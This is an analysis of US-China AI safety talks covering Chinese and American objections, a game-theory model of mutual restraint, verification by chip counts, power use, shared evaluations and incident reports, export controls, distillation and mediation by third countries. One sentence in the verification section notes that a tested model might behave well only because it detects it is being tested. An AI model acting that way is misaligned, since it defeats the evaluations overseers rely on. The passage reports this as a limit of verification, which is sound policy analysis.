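Wu Xinbo, dean of Fudan University's Institute of International Studies, told reporters in September 2026 that Washington was proposing AI talks as another way to delay China's progress. He said China "must be very careful", according to UDN, but he still wanted the two governments to meet and explain how each sees the risks. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had also warned that safety talks could become an attempt to contain China.

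Xie Hui of the China Institute of International Studies, a Foreign Ministry think tank, set out the reasoning in a commentary that month. Xie's example was a Reuters article about China preparing humanoid robots for war. Reuters had found no evidence of armed humanoids in active Chinese units, and the same article said the US Army was exploring military humanoids too. Xie asked whether to judge a technology's risk by how it is used or by who owns it. If ownership is the test, any Chinese advance counts as a threat and justifies new restrictions.

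Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on incident reports and testing methods, but only if they are reciprocal. In remarks translated by Concordia AI, she said China would not be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The Global Times commentary *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* warned that the language of arms control could "package unilateral constraints". It still proposed joint arrangements for reporting incidents and testing AI agents, as long as the same rules applied to both countries.

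These writers object less to rules than to Washington setting them. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, similarly argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

Bessent gave the suspicion some support in May. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), he said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world". But the texts of September 2026 place no limit on Chinese models, and keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists, the first subject Bessent proposed, would protect China as well. The United States also restricted China's access to chips for years without any safety talks, so refusing to talk would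 not protect China from containment.

### The case that dialogue backfires

American sceptics mainly object that talks leak secrets, that they give China more time, and that any resulting promise would bind only the United States. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made the first objection in May 2026, when he told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Two other senators, the Democrat Andy Kim and the Republican James Lankford, were open to talks, so the disagreement does not follow party lines.

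Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) attributes the second charge to American institutions such as the Council on Foreign Relations, which it says argue that China joins AI talks to narrow the gap and gain time to catch up. This Chinese summary may state the American views more strongly than the institutions do. Trump's talk of a conspiracy to benefit China comes close to the third charge.

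The third charge rests on a real difference between the two countries. An American company that broke a safety promise would have to worry about whistleblowers, journalists, courts and Congress. Fewer people could expose a Chinese company that did the same, and the state could silence them. Trivium China raises the possibility that Beijing would "shut the door" after a major AI incident and not share what had happened, as in the COVID-19 pandemic.

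The charge about leaks is weaker, because the biggest alleged theft did not need a dialogue. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which means putting questions to those models and training the companies' own models on the answers. China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that talks also give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

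The record so far favours the talks' defenders on the concern about buying time. Neither government agreed to slow anything down in September, and Trump said after the Washington summit that he still intended to outpace China, according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom the Fudan paper counts among the hawks, thinks the United States can hold safety talks and tighten export controls at the same time. However, Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. If Washington agreed, each round of talks would delay some controls, which is what the sceptics fear. The delay could be short, but frequent meetings would make it longer.

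Wu suspects that the talks will slow China down, while the American hawks suspect that the talks will help it catch up, and they can't both be right about the overall effect.

Leading Chinese AI developers are often more open with their models than their American counterparts. Many publish the weights, so an American laboratory can download a model and test it without asking anyone, whereas Chinese researchers can't do this with the leading American models. Outsiders know much less about what Chinese companies do before release. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results alongside any release in the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures cited by The Korea Times in September 2026.

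### When talk can help

In a "security dilemma", steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds software flaws can help to repair them or to exploit them.

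In a simple game that illustrates when talking might help, two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead. Each number is the value one country places on an outcome, and the other country has the same preferences.

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both countries, but restraint against a racing rival is the worst, so a country's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

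If each country sees a 50 per cent chance that the other will hold back, restraint has an expected value of 2 and racing 2.5, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If talks raised that estimate to 80 per cent and changed nothing else, restraint would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, and both would hold back.

But a country that intends to race also gains from being believed, because it gets 3 by racing if its rival holds back, but only 2 if its rival races too. It would therefore make the same promises as an honest country. A rival that believed those promises and held back would get 0, which is worse than the 2 it would have got by racing.

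Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) describes how states can overcome mistrust. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. States can build it with gestures that would be too risky for a state planning to cheat. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose military cuts and withdrawals in the late 1980s persuaded Western leaders that Soviet aims had changed. In AI, opening a large data centre to foreign inspectors might be a comparable gesture, since a government with something to hide there would be reluctant to do it.

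Dialogue may have helped produce the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in Track 2 talks on military AI, told KPBS that the agreement was possible only because of years of quiet unofficial dialogue. As a participant, he may overrate the talks, but the case fits the game-theory model because both sides gave up so little by making the promise that they needed only reassurance.

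Racing to build better models may be more tempting. Suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting military and economic lead. Each side then does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0), so even complete trust would not give it a reason to hold back.

A penalty for cheating can restore the first game. Suppose a country caught racing against a restrained rival loses 4, perhaps because other countries close their markets to its AI. If the chance of detection is one-half, the expected penalty is 2, and the value of cheating falls from 5 back to 3. Restraint is again the better choice for a country that is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will show restraint. With certain detection, that threshold falls to 40 per cent. If the chance of detection is a quarter or less, no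 amount of confidence makes restraint the better choice.

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold, including that the two countries value the outcomes equally. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers seem to think runaway self-improvement by AI is a long way off, and that Chinese companies want to move faster to close the gap. A country in that position might value mutual restraint at only 2.5, since a freeze would keep it behind. Racing would then be its better choice even in the first game, regardless of American reassurances.

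The game also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. If they did so one time in four, the same penalty would cut the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 3. A country that cheated could also expect 3 when the chance of detection is one-half, so it would no longer have a reason for restraint. A check that produces many false alarms can therefore be worse than one that misses some cheating.

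Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so either can respond to a breach by racing the following year. This favours restraint unless one successful round of racing would give a permanent lead. Governments also don't train most of the models, so a president might sincerely choose restraint and find that a company had raced anyway.

### What outsiders could check now

Four kinds of evidence are available with current technology: chip counts, data-centre power use, shared evaluations and incident reports. The US-China agreement of September 2026 covers only incident reports, and neither government has said how the other could check them.

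Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. A country could declare how many it has and where they are, and inspectors could compare the list with sales records and with serial numbers in the data centres. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips on the list were missing, a random check of 60 would find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time, however long the list is.

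This method reveals little about undeclared sites. American sales records would not make up for this, because Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41 per cent of shipments within China in 2025, according to Fudan University. Counting chips also does not show what they are being used for. Inspections could expose secrets about the hardware, its weaknesses and the building's security systems.

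Some researchers want the chips themselves to keep the records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of its training. This would show how a company had used its chips, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. In January 2026 the United States began requiring that certain chips sold to China first pass through the United States for testing, which has already raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Beijing is unlikely to welcome American chips that also record how they are used. It would be more likely to accept a separate monitoring device that both countries had designed and inspected.

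A site with 100,000 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of power if each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images of its substations and cooling equipment without the owner's permission, so this check reveals the least confidential information. Electricity meter readings would be more accurate, but they would also reveal to rivals how heavily a company uses its site.

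Electricity use can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread its work over several smaller sites. Distillation makes verification harder, because a company that trains its model on another model's answers may need much less computing power to reach a similar ability.

**Shared evaluations.** Two laboratories could run the same tests and compare results, which would show more about a model's dangers than counting chips or megawatts. The risk of exposing secrets depends on what is tested. Tests for false or biased answers reveal little, while tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may reveal what a government knows about its own weak points. Testers' methods are also sensitive, because techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve the model. For example, telling models to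 "think step by step" began as a prompt that raised scores, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

A developer could submit one model for testing and release another. To prevent this, testers could record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector with access to the released model could then confirm that the codes match without publishing the weights. The fingerprint cannot reveal a second model the developer never mentioned, or show whether the tested model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested.

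A government that receives an incident report can compare it with the victim's records, so a false report is risky for the sender. A lack of reports is much harder to check. If Beijing sent none for a year, Washington could not tell whether Chinese laboratories had been careful, had failed to notice their accidents or had hidden them. Reporting also means giving up some secrecy, because a useful account of a break-in may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

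These methods work better together. If two independent checks each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they have a 51 per cent chance, which is just enough to restore the first game. The chance of detecting a very large new data centre is probably higher, because it is visible from space and needs a big power supply. A company that quietly skipped a safety test would be much harder to catch. The two countries could therefore enforce a limit on large training sites more easily than a duty to test models, although testing would burden their companies far less.

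### Safety work that rivals can share

Both countries would trust these checks more if their own scientists helped develop them. There are precedents from the Cold War. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty limit on their size. In the early 1960s the United States had shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

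Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for AI research with the same property. They considered four dangers of joint work: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The first danger is real because some safety methods also improve performance. For instance, training models on human ratings of their answers made them both less harmful and more useful.

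The authors then applied these tests to four areas of work.

| Area | Why rivals might share it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | It can be limited to checking claims that both sides already know | Inspectors learn about hardware, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down existing knowledge | One country shapes the rules to suit its own companies |
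| Shared infrastructure | Common software makes results comparable | A partner uses shared computing power for harmful work |
| Evaluations | Each side can build on the other's tests | Tests of dangerous abilities guide a developer who wants those abilities |

They judged the first two areas less challenging than the other two but advised against none. The risk of a project depends more on its details than on the area it falls under. Software for running tests is infrastructure, but it carries little risk if each country keeps its own questions, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses a British program in this way. Hardware checks are a form of verification, but designing them may require close knowledge of a rival's chips.

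Bucknall and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the dangers. Developers could publish the code of a verification system and pay outsiders to look for flaws, which would make a hidden backdoor more likely to be found. Countries could also limit in advance what inspectors see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A data-centre inspection could similarly use a device that counts chips but records nothing about how they are connected.

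*Topics for Track IIs* (2024), an earlier study by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, identifies topics that Track 2 dialogues could cover without leaking sensitive information. The study, from an American research group called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes the lessons that countries had learned from regulating AI. China has had rules on algorithms and AI-generated content for years, so its experts would have lessons to share as well as to learn.

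Neither study measures how often cooperation has leaked secrets, so their rankings are reasoned judgements. None of the 2025 paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese experts might rank the dangers differently. Cai, for example, wants to exchange methods for evaluating models and probing them for flaws, which the paper treats as harder to share. Cai, Xiao and the paper all favour joint work on incident reporting and on ways to identify AI-generated content.

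Marking AI-generated content would be an easier place to start than agreeing on a shared definition of an AI incident, since many companies already do it and the methods reveal little about a model. It would help against fraud and deepfakes but do almost nothing about loss of control. A shared definition would do more, because each government could then require its companies to report the same kinds of events, but it would also expose more failures that companies and governments would prefer to hide.

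## Technological competition and export controls

A government would find a safety commitment unattractive if it expected the commitment to keep it in second place, even if inspectors could verify compliance. China's best models trail the American ones by about half a year, and Washington restricts the chips that could help close the gap. Chinese officials say Washington cannot sincerely ask for cooperation on safety while it maintains these restrictions. But China has agreed to AI talks and signed a safety declaration within weeks of new American controls, so the controls do not always prevent agreement.

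### What a trailing country wants from a limit

Competition can make a trailing country more or less willing to accept a limit, depending on the kind of limit. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A freeze on both countries' computing power would keep the ratio at 16 to 1, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse it. If they agreed on a ceiling of ten times China's present level, the United States would have to cut back while China could grow tenfold. Requiring both countries to test models before release would place some burden on each and leave the ratio about the same.

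China's positions on arms control have followed its strategic interests. It denounced the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and tested its first bomb the following year. It signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, two months after finishing its own tests. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space, where the United States was ahead.

A country may also accept rules because it now faces the dangers itself. Beijing tightened its rules on AI agents after OpenClaw spread through China, and Z.ai delayed releasing its model's weights once the model was nearly as good at hacking as American ones. If this is the main reason China makes commitments, Beijing should become more willing to regulate as Chinese models catch up with American ones. However, it has not yet accepted a limit on how capable Chinese models may become.

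Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, sees the opposite effect on talks. According to VOA, he said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. Both effects could be real, because a government can want rules against criminals using its models and still refuse to slow their development.

### How far behind China is

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind American models in late 2026, based on scores across dozens of tests. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a gap of six to seven months in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The two estimates are probably not independent, since the research group Epoch AI compiles a widely used index that gives a similar figure. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026)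 gives a gap of up to nine months.

Model rankings change faster than these estimates. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Politicians could have used these rankings to argue first that China had caught up and then that it was falling behind.

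The gap would be larger if Chinese developers had no American companies to follow. They can train on American models' answers, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and rent or smuggle American chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. That estimate is much less certain than a comparison of test scores because it depends on judging what Chinese engineers would have worked out for themselves.

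### Controls and meetings side by side

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. The table lists the main changes since then alongside the nearest relevant meeting or agreement.

| US step | Nearest meeting or agreement | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Biden and Xi meet in Bali, 14 November | 5 weeks before |
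| 17 October 2023: controls extended to weaker chips and more countries | China signs at Bletchley, 1 November; Woodside summit agrees on AI talks, 15 November | 2 and 4 weeks before |
| 29 March 2024: corrections to the 2023 rules | Geneva AI talks, 14 May | 7 weeks before |
| 2 December 2024: controls on advanced memory and 140 more listed entities | Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 16 November | 2 weeks after |
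| 13 January 2025: worldwide limits on chip exports, never enforced | China signs in Paris, 11 February | 4 weeks before |
| May 2025: warning against using Huawei's AI chips | US-China trade talks in London, June | About 4 weeks before |
| 29 September 2025: controls extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Xi offers AI cooperation in South Korea, 30 October | 4 weeks before |
| January 2026: sales of Nvidia's H200 chip allowed under licence | Beijing summit agrees on AI talks, 13–15 May | 4 months before |
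| 16 November 2026: controls on overseas data centres | Shenzhen summit, 19 November | 3 days before |

The strongest evidence against the blocking theory comes from autumn 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS tightened its rules on chipmaking equipment and extended licence requirements to 43 countries. Within a month, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI. The revision before the Geneva talks is weaker evidence because Beijing had less reason to cancel. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) found that it changed the rules mostly at the margins.

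The record under Trump fits the blocking theory better. China's Commerce Ministry called the September 2025 Affiliates Rule "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*). In October Beijing announced wide new controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened to cancel his meeting with Xi. They met anyway, and Washington then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) describes Washington as tacitly holding off on new technology restrictions in return for Chinese minerals. The AI agreements of May and September 2026 came during this lull, which may have made them easier to reach.

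The dates show that some agreement on AI is possible despite export controls, but not what China would have accepted without them. At Geneva, for example, the Chinese delegation wanted the controls lifted. A second round might have followed if Washington had been willing to discuss this, but the table can't include a meeting that never took place.

*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Trump often threatens or imposes technology measures just before he meets Xi, so their dates are also not random. If he uses them to gain leverage, controls and agreements will fall close together even when the controls weaken the agreements. Everything China accepted in these years required little of it, so it is unclear from the record whether it would accept a more demanding commitment under the same pressure.

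### The rule on overseas data centres

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them abroad. BIS had told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A new rule requires a licence for supplying chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units on the Commerce Department's scale, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer ones. That is a very small cluster by frontier standards.

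ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supplied a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and a third of the power suited to training the most advanced models. In its model, each 10% of this rented power that the remote access rule blocks leaves China's supply of frontier computing a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028, so the six months in the title would require blocking roughly half. The delay to Chinese models would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers could still learn from American ones.

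Enforcement is uncertain. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app, and an inspector may find it hard to tell what a rented chip is doing. BIS also has a record of leaks in its export controls, including a suspected diversion of Nvidia chips through the Singapore company Megaspeed.

American politics explains the rule's timing at least as well as diplomacy does. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reported that BIS issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced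 SI chips*. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Politico credited Bessent with pushing the rule through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

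China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but asked for "consultation and cooperation" in the same statement, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi then went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Despite the rule, he called for human control of AI at the summit. No Chinese countermeasure was publicly known by early December 2026. If the dialogue planned for 27 November did not take place, the rule is one possible reason, but neither government has said so.

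### Taiwan as a reason to stop talking

On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry publicly announced that it had halted consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, saying this was because Washington kept selling weapons to Taiwan. A month earlier Washington had approved the sale of drones and missiles worth about $360 million to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round of the consultations, in November 2023.

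The ministry's explanation may be incomplete. China disliked discussing its growing nuclear arsenal, and the arms sales gave it a publicly defensible reason to stop. China did not suspend the AI dialogue at the same time. In August 2024 the Chinese side still mentioned a second round of AI talks, and in November Xi accepted the Lima statement.

Disputes over Taiwan could still disrupt AI talks. Beijing suspended climate talks along with military ones after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, so a civilian subject offers little protection. But Beijing does not always respond this way. Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion in December 2025, and five months later Trump and Xi agreed to start their AI dialogue.

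China has not announced a suspension of AI talks over chips. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything "other than maybe Taiwan". China's different handling of AI and arms control talks is consistent with that ranking. It may also reflect what Beijing wants, since it can ask for looser chip rules in AI talks, whereas arms control talks were mostly about American questions.

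### Copied models and closed ones

Chip controls have made American models more valuable to Chinese developers as a source of training data. Asia Times reported that companies such as DeepSeek turned to distillation as Washington tightened the controls. Bessent said on 21 July 2026 that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones. Three US agencies made the accusation formally in September, and China rejected it.

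Companies commonly use distillation on their own models, and the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. This matters for safety because the copy may learn the original's skills without its refusals. For instance, a model trained on another's answers about computer security might find software flaws just as readily but not be trained to refuse criminals. The American developer's safety tests would not apply to the copy, so the Chinese developer would have to run new ones.

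American companies have responded by closing their models to Chinese users. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies abroad with majority Chinese ownership. The US government has also temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's models. Such limits make copying harder, but they also keep Chinese banks and power companies from using the models to find flaws in their own systems. Beijing took an interest in AI talks in 2026 partly because it feared being shut out. The same fear gives it a reason to build equivalent models at home, and once China had those, American limits on access would give Washington little to bargain with.

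### Keeping the lead while negotiating

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead, and should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Controls on chips and measures against distillation would lengthen the lead, and American companies could spend the extra months on safety.

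Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, she argues, the need to get further ahead could be used indefinitely to argue against regulating the speed of development. This is a strong objection, and supporters of the policy could answer it by specifying how many months of lead would be enough and how to measure them.

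Chinese leaders and state media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering that served American interests, and Beijing made no public offer to slow its own developers. His proposal gave Beijing little reason to do so, since it called for China's cooperation while keeping China behind. A Global Times commentary in July, quoted by Asia Times, had already argued that Washington no longer hoped to eliminate China as a competitor and was instead trying to prolong its own advantage.

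Washington may need Beijing's agreement to an AI slowdown less than either side assumes. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from in that time, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The argument's weak point is that China also makes progress without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish this independent ability from what Chinese developers take from American sources. They argue that the important measure is the size of the gap during a slowdown, which nobody has been able to observe directly.

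A China Daily editorial of 12 November 2026, four days before the data-centre rule, said that American actions contradicted American words because Washington was promoting AI cooperation while restricting exports. American officials see the controls as partly a safety measure. When BIS extended them in December 2024, it cited the danger that advanced models could help develop cyber or chemical weapons, according to RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024). There is also a precedent for combining export controls with cooperation. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union, and Washington still signed arms control treaties with Moscow. But those treaties limited both sides' weapons. Beijing would be less willing to accept an AI agreement that imposed new duties on China and left the American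 lead untouched.

The alternative is to offer access to technology in exchange for safety commitments. Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer, proposed a version of this in *Chips for Peace* (2024), in which countries that regulate frontier AI would share in its benefits and others would have trouble obtaining chips. He envisioned a coalition led by the United States, but Washington could offer China similar terms. It has already negotiated over technology controls, suspending the rule on subsidiaries as part of a trade truce, though it sought minerals in return rather than safety commitments.

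Critics of such a deal can point out that a country keeps the chips it has bought even if it later abandons its safety promises. Rented computing power avoids this problem because the owner can cut off access. Under the November rule, BIS will decide on each licence individually, and has not said what it will consider. It could require a Chinese developer to share its safety test results or report serious incidents as a condition of a licence, but it has given no sign of planning to.

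It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede for access to American chips. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times. Chinese developers seem keener. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in South-East Asia, ChinaTalk reported, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. An offer of rented American chips might therefore win safety promises more easily from the companies than from a government that wants them to buy Chinese chips.

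## Third countries as hosts and mediators

Third countries can offer the United States and China a neutral place to meet, invite a government that others would leave out, or draft a text that both might sign. They can also keep researchers from both countries working together when officials are not speaking. Switzerland, Britain, France and Singapore have each done at least one of these things since 2023, but no third country can lift American chip controls or order a Chinese laboratory to hold back a model.

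### Britain's invitation to Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections from some senior members of his party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to reconsider and stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, called the invitation "astonishing" and said that engaging with Beijing "only makes us look weak", The Independent reported. Some other Conservative critics of China supported the invitation. Sunak said inviting China was the right thing to do, but admitted shortly before the summit that he could not be certain it would come.

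There is much less public evidence of objections from allied governments. Truss appealed to the allies' interests, but that does not show that any of them had complained. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, says that Sunak had presumably obtained American consent.

Oliver Dowden, Sunak's deputy prime minister, said Britain would keep some sessions for "like-minded" countries, according to Dao Insights. Chinese officials were to attend only the first day, but Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice-minister, was there on both. His ministry announced afterwards that he had attended the second day's ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed China among the participants and he did not appear in the group photograph (The Japan Times, 2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that he was in that day's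 closed meetings.

This arrangement probably helped Sunak with his critics, since he could say that the second day was for friendly countries. The invitation allowed China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, but China did not join the smaller group's agreement on testing the next day.

### French drafting

In May 2024, during Xi's state visit to Paris, France and China issued a ten-point joint declaration on AI and global governance (Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024)). The two governments promised effective measures against the potential and actual risks of AI (Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024)). They also agreed that governance should be flexible enough for a changing technology while protecting personal data and users' rights (Digital Watch's *China and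 France issued joint statement on AI governance*). None of these promises would require a developer to run a particular test. But China had agreed to a written text on AI risk with an American ally about a week before its officials met the Americans in Geneva, where the two sides reached no agreement.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part in drafting the declaration, according to Digital Watch. He had signed the first IDAIS statement six months earlier and later became one of CnAISDA's leaders. This is a rare documented case of a participant in an unofficial dialogue helping to draft a text that Xi endorsed. It doesn't show that any particular wording came from the dialogue, and the declaration's language is so general that writing it didn't require a scientist.

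France consulted more widely before the Paris summit of February 2025. With India, it led a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, which spent seven months looking for points of consensus (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier, as its special envoy and signed the summit's statement. Zhang far outranked Wu, the official China had sent to Bletchley.

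China signed the declaration that France drafted for the 2025 Paris summit, but the United States and Britain refused. A mediator's draft has to satisfy both China and the United States, and France's failure to do this was partly bad luck. Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit, and his administration was hostile to international rules on AI. A year later in New Delhi, India got both China and the United States to sign a text that contained no concrete commitments.

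When Emmanuel Macron visited China in December 2025, France and China issued a text on global governance that named the AI declaration as one of its foundations, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Neither government has publicly identified a Chinese rule or test that resulted from the declaration.

### Research in Singapore

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. The United States and China were then charging each other tariffs of more than 100 per cent, and their governments had not held a round of AI talks for almost a year. The meeting resulted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A committee of eight, including Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, circulated a draft based on existing research plans, and the participants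 commented on it in several rounds.

The document divides the research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes better tests of dangerous abilities, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers how to build a trustworthy system. Researchers specify what it should do, design it to do that, and then verify that it does.
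- **Control** starts once the system is in use. It covers ways to monitor the system and intervene, to track AI across society, and to help institutions adapt.

The areas work as successive layers of defence. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, assessors would measure how much help it gives, developers would try to remove the dangerous knowledge, and monitors would look for suspicious requests after release. The document argues that rivals can share some of this work without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for customers.

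The American contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Chinese contributors came from universities and state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but not from China's large technology companies. All contributors took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also contributed, but the only American government office on the list is a New York City office.

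Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, which led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors came from 13 countries and this time included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as two people from CAICT, which gave Beijing's standard-writers a direct part in the work. There was still no identifiable US federal agency among the contributors, so the US government would have to hear about the work from companies or academics.

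The new edition added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also recommends research that directly affects Chinese developers, on testing what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it to cause harm, before anyone publishes its weights. Alibaba staff helped produce the document, but the company has not promised to run the test.

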